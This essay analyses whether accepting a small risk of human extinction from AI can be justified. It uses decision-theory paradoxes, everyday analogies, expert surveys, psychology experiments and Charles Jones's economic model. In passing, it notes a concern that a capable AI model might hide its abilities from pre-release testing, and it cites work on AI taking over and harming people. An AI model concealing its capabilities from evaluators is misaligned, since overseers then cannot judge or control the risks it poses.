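### The cost of every way out

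Cowen's bet is easy to refuse because the chance of disaster is so large. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a more tempting series of bets. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so no single trade changes your odds much. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

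Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory ranks some tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing, however good the sure thing and however tiny the chance.
- A timid theory sometimes allows you to refuse a slightly smaller chance of a better prize, no matter how much better the prize is.
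- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. Unless the theory is timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability, so a chain of improvements leads from a sure prize to a tiny chance of an enormous one. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks that tiny chance above the sure prize, which makes it reckless.

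Bankman-Fried's view is reckless, since he maximised expected value and set no limit on it. Capping value avoids recklessness but makes the theory timid, because once a prize is close to the cap, no improvement can justify a little more risk. Kelly betting is timid about total loss, since no prize can make up for any chance of it. Ignoring very small probabilities also leads to timidity, because a prize counts for nothing if a slight fall in its probability takes it below the threshold.

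Buchak's formula also leads to recklessness if value has no upper limit. Someone who squares probabilities treats a one-in-a-trillion chance as one in 10<sup>24</sup>, so she demands a far bigger prize before she accepts the gamble, but some prize is still big enough to make her accept it.

Each feature has further problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a timid theory can make the best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect, and that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good. When Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about the limits of his utilitarianism, Bankman-Fried said that the mathematics works well only while the numbers are finite, and that nobody seemed happy with where they ended up after thinking about infinity.

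None of this is a reason to accept Cowen's bet. A drop from certainty to 51% is not slight, so someone can refuse the bet without being timid in this sense. The trilemma does mean that every rule gives uncomfortable answers for some gambles, so an odd result in an extreme case is not enough to discredit a rule. For decisions about a real technology, with a limited prize and a risk of perhaps 1%, a rule's timidity about astronomically large prizes seems a minor drawback.

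### Whether repeated risks add up to certainty

Cowen's question about playing again also applies to a society that keeps accepting new technologies. *On extinction risk over time and AI* uses it to argue that humanity must stop taking extinction risks now. If humanity keeps taking them, the essay argues, one will eventually kill everyone, so it must stop at some point. But people who promise to stop later can make the same promise next time, and so never stop. The essay compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, which a player would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving.

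Suppose each release of a new AI system carries a 2% risk of extinction, the most that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept. The chance of extinction after *n* releases is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

The cumulative risk of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release. It reaches 87% after 100 releases and 99% after 228. With one release a month, extinction would be more likely than not within three years.

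The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk, which may not be true. For example, the doubt in 1945 about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air concerned a single fact about nitrogen, so the risk did not build up over more than 2,000 nuclear tests. If the 2% similarly reflects doubt about whether a whole class of AI systems is dangerous, the first few releases may resolve most of that doubt.

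Independent risks need not add up to certainty either, if they shrink quickly enough. If the first release carries a 2% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 4%, however many releases there are. So someone can accept a risk now without accepting near-certain extinction later. But anyone who accepts the first 2% should be able to say why the next risk will be smaller, or why the same benefits will not justify taking it again. If they cannot, the essay's case for distrusting promises to stop later is reasonable.

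*On extinction risk over time and AI* allows two exceptions, one for a technology that lowers the overall risk of extinction and one for a technology that prevents something worse, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A commenter on the essay took the first exception further, arguing that success with advanced AI would not be "just another draw out of the extinction urn", because a sufficiently capable and safe system might protect humanity from all later dangers and so end the series of gambles.

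Whether that makes the gamble worthwhile depends on the baseline risk. Suppose a technology carries a one-time 2% risk of extinction and, if it works, removes all extinction risk afterwards. If humanity would otherwise face a risk of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk without the technology exceeds 2% after 21 years. If the baseline risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, that takes about 2,000 years.

The second case leaves plenty of time to make the technology safer. Ten years of waiting would add only 0.01 percentage points of baseline risk, so for survival alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the 2% risk below 1.99%. The same reader thought that literal extinction from causes other than AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and therefore favoured working towards a global pause of at least several decades. The reader also understood why a single laboratory might go ahead anyway,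 since its competitors would probably take the same gamble if it stopped.

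## The taxi, the aeroplane and one's own child

Few people have settled views about doubling the Earth. Several writers on AI therefore use everyday gambles that would put readers and their families at risk. Nearly everyone refuses these bets, and the writers infer that AI companies should likewise refuse to risk human extinction for the technology's benefits.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström begins his essay on AI with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump it. You calculate that this would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström assumes that you would politely decline. He then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. (Häggström dated the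 essay 6 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day.)

Declining is clearly right. If each person in the car has 40 years left to live, the expected loss for each of them is

$$0.01 \times 40 \text{ years} = 0.4 \text{ years} \approx 146 \text{ days}$$

That is about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. The jump would break even only if the chance of a fatal crash were about 1 in 4 million.

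The benefit here is so small that a strict maximiser of expected value and the most cautious parent would both decline, so we can't use the example to decide which of them is right about AI. It also shows little about 1% risks in general. At a 1% risk, the jump would have to add about five months to each person's life for its expected benefit to equal its expected harm. The disease cure carries the same risk, but if it adds ten years to each life, its benefit is about 25 times what is needed.

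The same risk of a crash can become acceptable if the purpose of the trip is to remove a serious harm. Suppose one of your relatives is your daughter, who has stopped breathing, and the hospital is across the canal. The jump still exposes four people to a 1% risk of death, or 0.04 expected deaths. If arriving five minutes sooner raises her chance of survival by more than about four percentage points, jumping saves lives on average. If it raises her chance by thirty points, many parents would tell the driver to jump, though he might reasonably disagree because she is not his daughter.

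Häggström lists three differences between the taxi case and AI, and he thinks all of them make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

First, the taxi's odds are known, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Häggström doubts that testing before release can supply them, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. As with the collider reports, such doubt matters most when the official estimate is very low. But if a person's estimate of 1% already averages over everything she thinks possible, the lack of reliable odds doesn't raise it. She would need a further reason for caution, such as Gardiner's principle for decisions with unknown probabilities.

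The second difference is scale. Eight billion people are at risk instead of four people, and Häggström accepts that GPT-5 might also do far more good than saving five minutes. He holds that in both cases the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the intended good. That is true of the taxi, but for AI as a whole it depends on how large the benefits are and whose lives count. If the hoped-for benefit is something like the disease cure, each person now alive could gain ten years or lose 40, so the possible loss is four times the gain. If future people count too, the possible loss may again be vastly greater.

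Häggström's claim is more convincing about a single release. OpenAI could have released GPT-5 later, after more testing, so releasing it in August gave users only some extra months with a better product. That benefit then has to be compared with the risk from that one release. Häggström puts current risk levels from AI "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", but that figure seems to describe the whole course of AI development rather than any single model.

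His third difference is that the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the people he may be endangering. This lack of consent does count in favour of restraint whatever the odds, although what it would mean for a whole society to agree to a risk is a separate problem.

### The aeroplane and the survey behind it

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) posed a better-known test in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay for The New York Times. They asked whether you would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it told you there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on it. They argued that AI companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. The television interviewer Lester Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin put the question to him (*Video Link*).

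The figures come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Harari and colleagues wrote that over 700 researchers had answered a question about future AI risk, and that half of them put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more.

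The claim that half the researchers gave a probability of 10% or more fits only one of two questions that AI Impacts put to random subsets of its respondents. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and its 149 answers had a median of 5%. The other asked for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and its 162 answers had a median of 10%. The second median should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or a result of the common tendency to find a more detailed story more likely.

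Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got at least 10% from 48% of them and zero from 25%. Raskin said on television, roughly, that nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of something extremely bad, which is fair. It is less accurate to say that half of 700 researchers put the chance of extinction that high.

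Critics have also questioned who answered these surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored an invitation to one of them, speculates that they attract more junior people eager to be heard. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation does not mention risk and that people rarely skip the questions they see. In the 2023 survey, which used very similar questions, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result, but the guesses may still be inaccurate.

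None of this matters much for the aeroplane, however. The risk of death on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). As with the taxi, the size of the benefit determines whether a risk is worth taking. A 10% chance of death would take four years of expected life from a passenger with 40 years left, and no ordinary journey is worth that. Nobody would board at 5% either, or at 0.1%.

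The exact probability of extinction would matter for a technology with large potential benefits, but estimates for AI vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two forecasts. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century. The forecasts cover different outcomes over different periods, but their figures differ by a factor of 80. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, and that the spread mostly shows how little anyone knows.

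The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objects to the comparison because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while he calls the AI estimates "just made-up numbers". He is right that the two kinds of estimate differ, but that doesn't make the plane any more attractive. Most people would also leave the plane in *the rhetoric of ruin* (2026), where the head of the airline tells passengers that the company does not fully understand aerospace science, cannot estimate the odds of a crash, and needs the profits from their trip.

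Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) offered another version after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In it, Boeing's head of safety warns a passenger just before takeoff that the company's future planes have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that nobody there knows how to prevent one. This version is closer to the situation with AI because those planes do not exist yet. The passenger would naturally tell Boeing not to build them until it has solved the problem, and would not need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 1% to say so.

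All these versions of the analogy leave out AI's potential benefits. When AI Impacts asked about AI's long-run effects, respondents on average gave a 14% chance to an extremely bad outcome and a 24% chance to an extremely good one, such as rapid growth in human flourishing. The aeroplane analogy keeps the 14% chance of disaster but replaces the 24% chance of an extremely good outcome with an ordinary flight. Someone might still refuse the gamble with both chances included, but the decision would take some thought.

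The aeroplane test assumes that a passenger who stays at the gate faces no risk. If the plane is leaving an island where a volcano is about to kill one in five of those who remain, boarding is safer than staying, even with a 10% chance of a crash, unless a better plane will arrive in time. Whether AI resembles a routine flight or an evacuation depends on how much risk we face without it.

### An aviation standard for AI

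Some people use the safety of flying as a standard for AI policy. Noetel and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians and found that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel writes that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day.

The figures are consistent if Noetel is comparing expected deaths per year. He puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year. Multiplying by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which would fill five planes with roughly 330 people each. But five crashes a day would kill people visibly and constantly. The most likely number of deaths from an AI catastrophe in any year is zero, and the average comes from a small chance of an enormous number. People who would never fly if five planes crashed every day might accept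 the AI risk, or might find it worse.

The same method gives an acceptable-risk limit. If AI may cause no more expected deaths than aviation does, the highest permitted risk of extinction is

$$\frac{150}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per year}$$

or about 1 in 50 million. This is some twenty million times looser than the limit Adrian Kent derived from nuclear waste policy, and the Brookhaven collider would have met it even at the main upper bound calculated from the survival of stars. But it is far stricter than anything AI researchers think they can promise. It also counts only present people and takes no account of benefits, and most people who die in air crashes had chosen to fly.

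### Staking a child

Writers often add children to these tests. CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* first asks whether you would take a drug with a 25% chance of killing you, then whether you would risk taking the whole human race with you, including the children and babies. (Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave Axios the same figure in 2025, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.) The most direct version is whether a parent would accept a 1% chance that her child dies in exchange for whatever AI may bring.

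Bringing in a child changes the question itself as well as its emotional force. An adult who enjoys danger may accept a risk for himself, but he cannot assume that his daughter shares his tastes, and she may be too young to say. A parent is also supposed to decide for the child's sake rather than his own. Hans Jonas used the care of a newborn as his model of responsibility for similar reasons.

Good parents accept many risks of the kind the test assumes they refuse. They drive children to football matches, at a risk of death of perhaps one in several million per trip. They also accept very large risks when the alternative is worse. Some babies are born with a heart whose left side is too small to pump blood around the body, and without surgery nearly all die within weeks. In an American trial published in 2010 that compared two forms of the first operation, 26% of the babies in one group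 and 36% in the other had died or received a transplant within a year. Nobody thinks the parents were reckless to agree. A court may even overrule parents who refuse a life-saving treatment that carries a much lower risk than this surgery.

Parents have much less freedom when the child has nothing to gain. In *Prince v. Massachusetts*, a 1944 case about a girl distributing religious magazines, the US Supreme Court observed that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. American rules on medical research set definite limits based on a similar idea. Subpart D of Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers research on children that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. A study normally needs a parent's permission, and it must always fit one of four categories.

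| Type of study | Condition for approval |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk, about that of daily life or a routine check-up | No further limit on risk |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and compares at least as well as the alternatives |
| More than minimal risk, with no direct benefit to the child | Only a minor increase over minimal risk, and likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition |
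| Any other study of a serious problem affecting children | Special approval by the department's head, after expert advice and public comment |

A 1% risk of death would therefore be acceptable in a trial that offered a dying child her best hope, but far too high in a study that offered a healthy child no benefit, however much other people might learn from it.

Applied by analogy to the disease cure, these rules lead to different conclusions for sick and healthy children. For a child with leukaemia, a cure with a 1% risk is better than many treatments she might otherwise receive. A healthy child might benefit from the cure decades later, but she might also benefit from a safer version developed in the meantime, so the risk is hard to justify for her sake. The laboratory cannot treat the sick child without endangering the healthy one, whereas a research committee can leave the healthy child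 out of the study.

The limits on research with children can't be applied directly to AI, mainly because they assume that a child outside the study is no worse off than before. If AI would prevent deaths among children, or protect them from another catastrophe, keeping it from them would also carry a risk. The limits do support the narrower conclusion that a parent's willingness to accept danger for a sick child doesn't justify endangering a healthy one for someone else's profit.

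### How people judge risks in experiments

People's answers to questions like these can also depend on features that seem irrelevant. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. Participants named the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000.

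Most people set their limit well below that. Among those who did, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and so leave the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from flu. Some participants said they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but less so, or not at all, for a death from flu. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harms from doing nothing over equal or smaller harms from acting. Reluctance to vaccinate grew when Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain group of children, and that no test could identify them, even though the overall risk was the same.

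Later evidence is mixed, but omission bias is probably real, though not everyone has it. In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that the way earlier studies asked their questions had exaggerated the effect, and in their own experiments they found little general preference for the risks of not vaccinating over those of vaccinating. Baron and Ritov replied that some people show the bias while others show the reverse. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found a moderate effect overall, with some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged blame and morality than when they made decisions.

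Omission bias cannot explain why people refuse to jump the bridge, since waiting there is harmless. It could distort a judgement about AI if refusing the technology also left people in danger. A parent who would refuse a vaccine that is safer than going without it might, for the same reason, refuse AI that made people safer overall.

In a 2006 study by Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, people who imagined choosing for their child were more willing to accept a risky treatment that lowered the overall danger than people who imagined choosing for themselves. The 2,399 participants, from an American internet sample, each took the role of a patient, a parent, a doctor treating one patient, or a medical director writing guidelines. In one scenario, a flu carried a 10% risk of death, and a vaccine that prevented it carried a 5% risk. Only 48% of the patients chose the vaccine, compared with 57%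 of the parents, 63% of the medical directors and 73% of the doctors. In a second scenario, about a slow-growing cancer, 60% of the patients and 72% of the parents chose the chemotherapy that lowered the risk.

So imagining responsibility for a child made people somewhat more willing to take an active risk that reduced the total danger, but 43% of those in the parent's role still turned down the safer option. The difference between choosing for oneself and for others may also depend on the setting. Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu pooled a wide range of studies in 2020 and found that people took more risk for others than for themselves, but the average difference was very small. These experiments don't support the idea that people are consistently much stricter about risk when asked about their own child.

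The wording of a risk also affects people's choices. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term survival, but some patients die during the operation. Some participants read that 90 of every 100 patients survive surgery, and others read the equivalent statement that 10 of every 100 die. Among participants who were told the names of the treatments and given figures in this form, 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

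In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues published Many Labs, a replication project that tested a related problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Among more than 6,000 participants, they found the same kind of framing effect, at about half its original size.

Wording can therefore tip a close choice. "A 99% chance of curing most disease" may well attract people who would refuse "a 1% chance of killing everyone". Rewording probably would not persuade people to accept the taxi or the aeroplane. A plane with a 90% chance of arriving safely still sounds terrible, and no known framing effect comes near a factor of 42,000.

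A much larger prize divides the public. About half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Even if the catastrophe meant certain death, someone with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years on average and gain almost 20. The earlier model of risk aversion, which squares the probability of success, would only double the expected loss. The people who refused were either far more cautious than that or had other reasons. They may have doubted the benefits, cared about their descendants, or objected to anyone taking such a risk with the whole population. The same survey found 80% support for delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. These are answers to brief hypothetical questions, but they suggest that a small prize is not the only reason people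 refuse.

### What family tests leave out about extinction

In the taxi and plane examples, everyone aboard dies but the rest of the world goes on. Extinction leaves no one to go on, and most people do not seem to notice this difference unprompted. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported studies of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They used a version of Derek Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They tested how many people agreed with Parfit that the difference between the second and third is greater than the difference between the first and second.

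In the main British experiment, only 23% of participants judged human extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It was 50% when the instructions asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a far better future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, and give weight to the lost future only when something draws their attention to it.

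A family test keeps attention on the deaths, which suits the person-affecting view, but it is almost no help in judging whether the end of humanity would be worse than the sum of those deaths. Refusing to jump the bridge does not show any concern for the next billion years. A reader who would jump for a large enough reward has not considered that losing a bet with humanity would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing.

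A strong reaction to these tests also doesn't mean that people make preventing extinction their top priority. In a related set of studies from 2023, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that Americans typically put the chance of human extinction this century at about 5%. They wanted society to spend much more on preventing it, but thought the chance would have to be around 30% before it should become the highest priority. People who would never board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing evidently apply a different standard to the world as a whole.

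### Whether the intuitions track a duty of care

Many philosophers would question whether the parent who refuses the vaccine has made a mistake, as the word "bias" implies. On a common moral view, it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save her, so a parent who gives her child a vaccine that proves fatal bears a responsibility that she would not bear if the child died of flu. Drivers, pilots and parents have duties to the people in their charge that go beyond producing the best average result. People who instinctively refuse in a family test may be quickly and reliably sensing such a duty.

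This defence is strongest for the taxi driver. He is responsible for his passengers' safety, and a shorter journey doesn't justify endangering them. The defence is weaker for the vaccine, because a parent's duty is to protect the child, and the child is more likely to survive with the vaccine. In Zikmund-Fisher's experiment, the people who imagined being responsible for someone else moved in that direction. If their choices reflect a duty of care, that duty is to look for the option that leaves the child safest overall, which will sometimes mean taking a frightening action.

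A parent may also reasonably refuse because she distrusts the person giving her the odds. The experiments stipulate the odds, but a real parent hears them from someone who may stand to gain. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled with other people's money. If a driver who was paid by the trip told you that the jump was 99.99% safe, you would be right to refuse. Someone who refuses for this reason is rejecting the estimate rather than the gamble as described, and she could reasonably change her mind if independent people confirmed the odds.

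A duty of care is still a limited guide to policy, because each parent owes it to particular children. The parent of a dying child cannot wait decades for a safer version of the cure, as the parent of a healthy child can. Both may judge correctly what is best for their own child and reach opposite conclusions, but the laboratory has to decide for both.

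## Scott Aaronson's two per cent and Charles Jones's growth model

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working at OpenAI on ways to make its products safer, and people kept telling him that the company was endangering the world. That month, in *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

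### What the 2% was meant to buy

Aaronson was thinking of answers such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem about prime numbers), the true quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness. He would refuse the trade if everyone died immediately after learning the answers.

Häggström later described a different trade, in which Aaronson accepts the 2% because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson only touched on that hope in the original post. He asked whether AI could help with crises such as climate change and war, and answered that he didn't know but wanted to see what happened when people tried. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he repeated that 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for answers, and noted that some readers had mistaken the figure for a forecast.

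Aaronson also forecast a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". People probably confuse the two arguments because they happen to share a figure.

Aaronson's two reasons for accepting a risk of extinction, the answers to great questions and the chance that AI saves humanity, need very different defences. Among 8 billion people, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Answers to great questions are mostly a pure benefit, meaning one that does not prevent harm, and on Seana Shiffrin's view such a benefit cannot justify endangering people who have not agreed. But if AI is as likely to save humanity as to end it, the two chances cancel, and Aaronson does not have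 to trade lives for knowledge.

A number of this kind mainly reflects the preferences of the person who gives it. For someone with 40 years left, a 2% chance of death shortens expected life by 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. A scientist might gladly accept that loss to understand quantum gravity, but someone who has never wondered about it would not. Aaronson gave no calculation that others could check. He claimed no special authority, and in *Quips are what I've got* (2023) he wrote that he had no belief system for deciding whether to pause AI.

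Stating the number lets other people compare it with a forecast. One commenter thought no reasonable person could put the risk from AI below 30%, and told Aaronson that he should therefore oppose AI. That would follow if the answers were the only benefit, but Aaronson could reply that a larger benefit would justify a larger risk. To say how much larger, he would need a way to compare benefits with deaths.

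### Jones's stopping rule

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, proposed such a method in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Suppose that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, and that each year of use carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years, *T*, to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors keep the same level of consumption forever. If people start with consumption *c*<sub>0</sub>, and *u*(*c*) is the value of living for a year at consumption *c*, the planner maximises

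$$e^{-\delta T} \times u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life is for the survivors. One more year of use costs a *δ* chance of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *gc*, which is worth *gc* times *u*′(*c*), the value of a little extra consumption. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, and rearranging that condition gives Jones's rule:

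$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c \, u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption, so *v* starts at 6.

With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption (*v* = 6), the first year of AI brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, *v* rises, and she stops when it reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. With a 2% risk, the expected loss in the first year would be 12%, so she would never start. The highest yearly risk at which she would start is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%.

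How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Economists often describe this with a single number, here called the curvature. At a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life. If today's consumption counts as 1, then

$$v(c) = 6 + \ln c = 10, \quad \text{so} \quad c = e^4 \approx 55$$

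Growing 55-fold at 10% a year takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e<sup>-0.4</sup>, or 33%. At a curvature of 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, and

$$v(c) = 7c - 1 = 10, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{11}{7} \approx 1.57$$

That takes only 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. Jones's own table gives the same results and adds a third case.

| Curvature | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
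|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction raises expected welfare by only 12%. The value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10, but humanity has only a two-thirds chance of surviving, so expected welfare rises from 6 to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would achieve most of this gain, raising expected welfare by 9% with an 18% risk of extinction. Someone who gave extinction even a little more weight than Jones does would therefore stop much sooner.

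### How fast extra consumption loses value

If utility has a curvature of 2, no amount of wealth can raise the value of a year of life above 7. The average American is already at 6, so even unlimited consumption would improve her life by only a sixth. She has little reason to risk her life for growth, however fast. But logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any risk.

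Kelly betting also uses a logarithm, but it rules out any risk of total loss. Jones's model can accept some risk of extinction because he sets the value of being dead at zero. The average American would therefore lose 6 units a year from extinction, a finite loss that enough growth can outweigh.

Jones also considers a singularity, meaning growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach one, a result Jones finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend his analysis to several ways AI might take over and later harm people. They conclude that if the extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI, unless utility is unbounded.

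Nobody can settle the curvature of the utility function by observing people who are 55 times richer than Americans. But Jones's ceiling is on the utility from consumption, and some benefits of AI are hard to describe as consumption. For example, people could not buy more of Aaronson's answers if they were richer. Health may be another exception, and Jones treats it separately.

### Why longer lives raise the tolerated risk

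In Jones's second model, the risk comes once, when people first adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Successful AI brings 10% growth or infinite consumption, and it may also halve the death rate. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
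|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The case with a curvature of 2 shows where the figures come from. Each later year counts for 2% less than the one before, half because some people have died and half because Jones discounts the future by a net 1%. A future at the ceiling of 7 is then worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people start one unit below the ceiling and slowly approach it, so that future is worth 325. Infinite consumption is therefore worth a risk of up to

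$$1 - \frac{325}{350} \approx 7\%$$

Halving the death rate lowers the yearly reduction from 2% to 1.5%, and the same future is then worth 7/0.015, or 467. The tolerated risk rises to

$$1 - \frac{325}{467} \approx 30\%$$

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both change life expectancy. With ordinary 2% growth, halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of about 26%, so economic growth contributes very little to the 29%. Nick Bostrom later made longer life the main benefit in his comparison of AI with risky surgery.

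Jones's simple treatment of mortality makes this medical advance much larger than it sounds. He assumes a 1% chance of dying each year at every age, so halving it adds 100 years to life expectancy. In real populations, the death rate roughly doubles with every eight years of adult age, so halving it at all ages would add only about eight years. Justifying a risk of 25% or more would require AI to slow or reverse ageing.

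### Future people and the planner

Jones includes future people in his calculations. In the first model, the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because the people who would die are the same people who would become richer. The second model counts births. The more important choice is how heavily to discount the future. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%, and it would approach zero if later years counted as much as this one.

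If AI also halves the death rate, though, the tolerated risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever, and with almost no discounting this outweighs nearly everything else. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who cares only about total welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. This gamble is close to Tyler Cowen's bet on a second Earth, and many people would reject it for the same reasons.

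Jones also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since the danger to any one person is the same. He notes that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, as Derek Parfit did, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

Deciding for everyone is harder to justify when people's incomes differ, because they would accept different risks. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. If she shared in the growth, she would favour using AI for more than five years even at a 2% yearly risk, which comes to a 10% chance of extinction. The average American would not use it at all at that yearly risk, so a planner who follows either person's preference imposes the result on the other.

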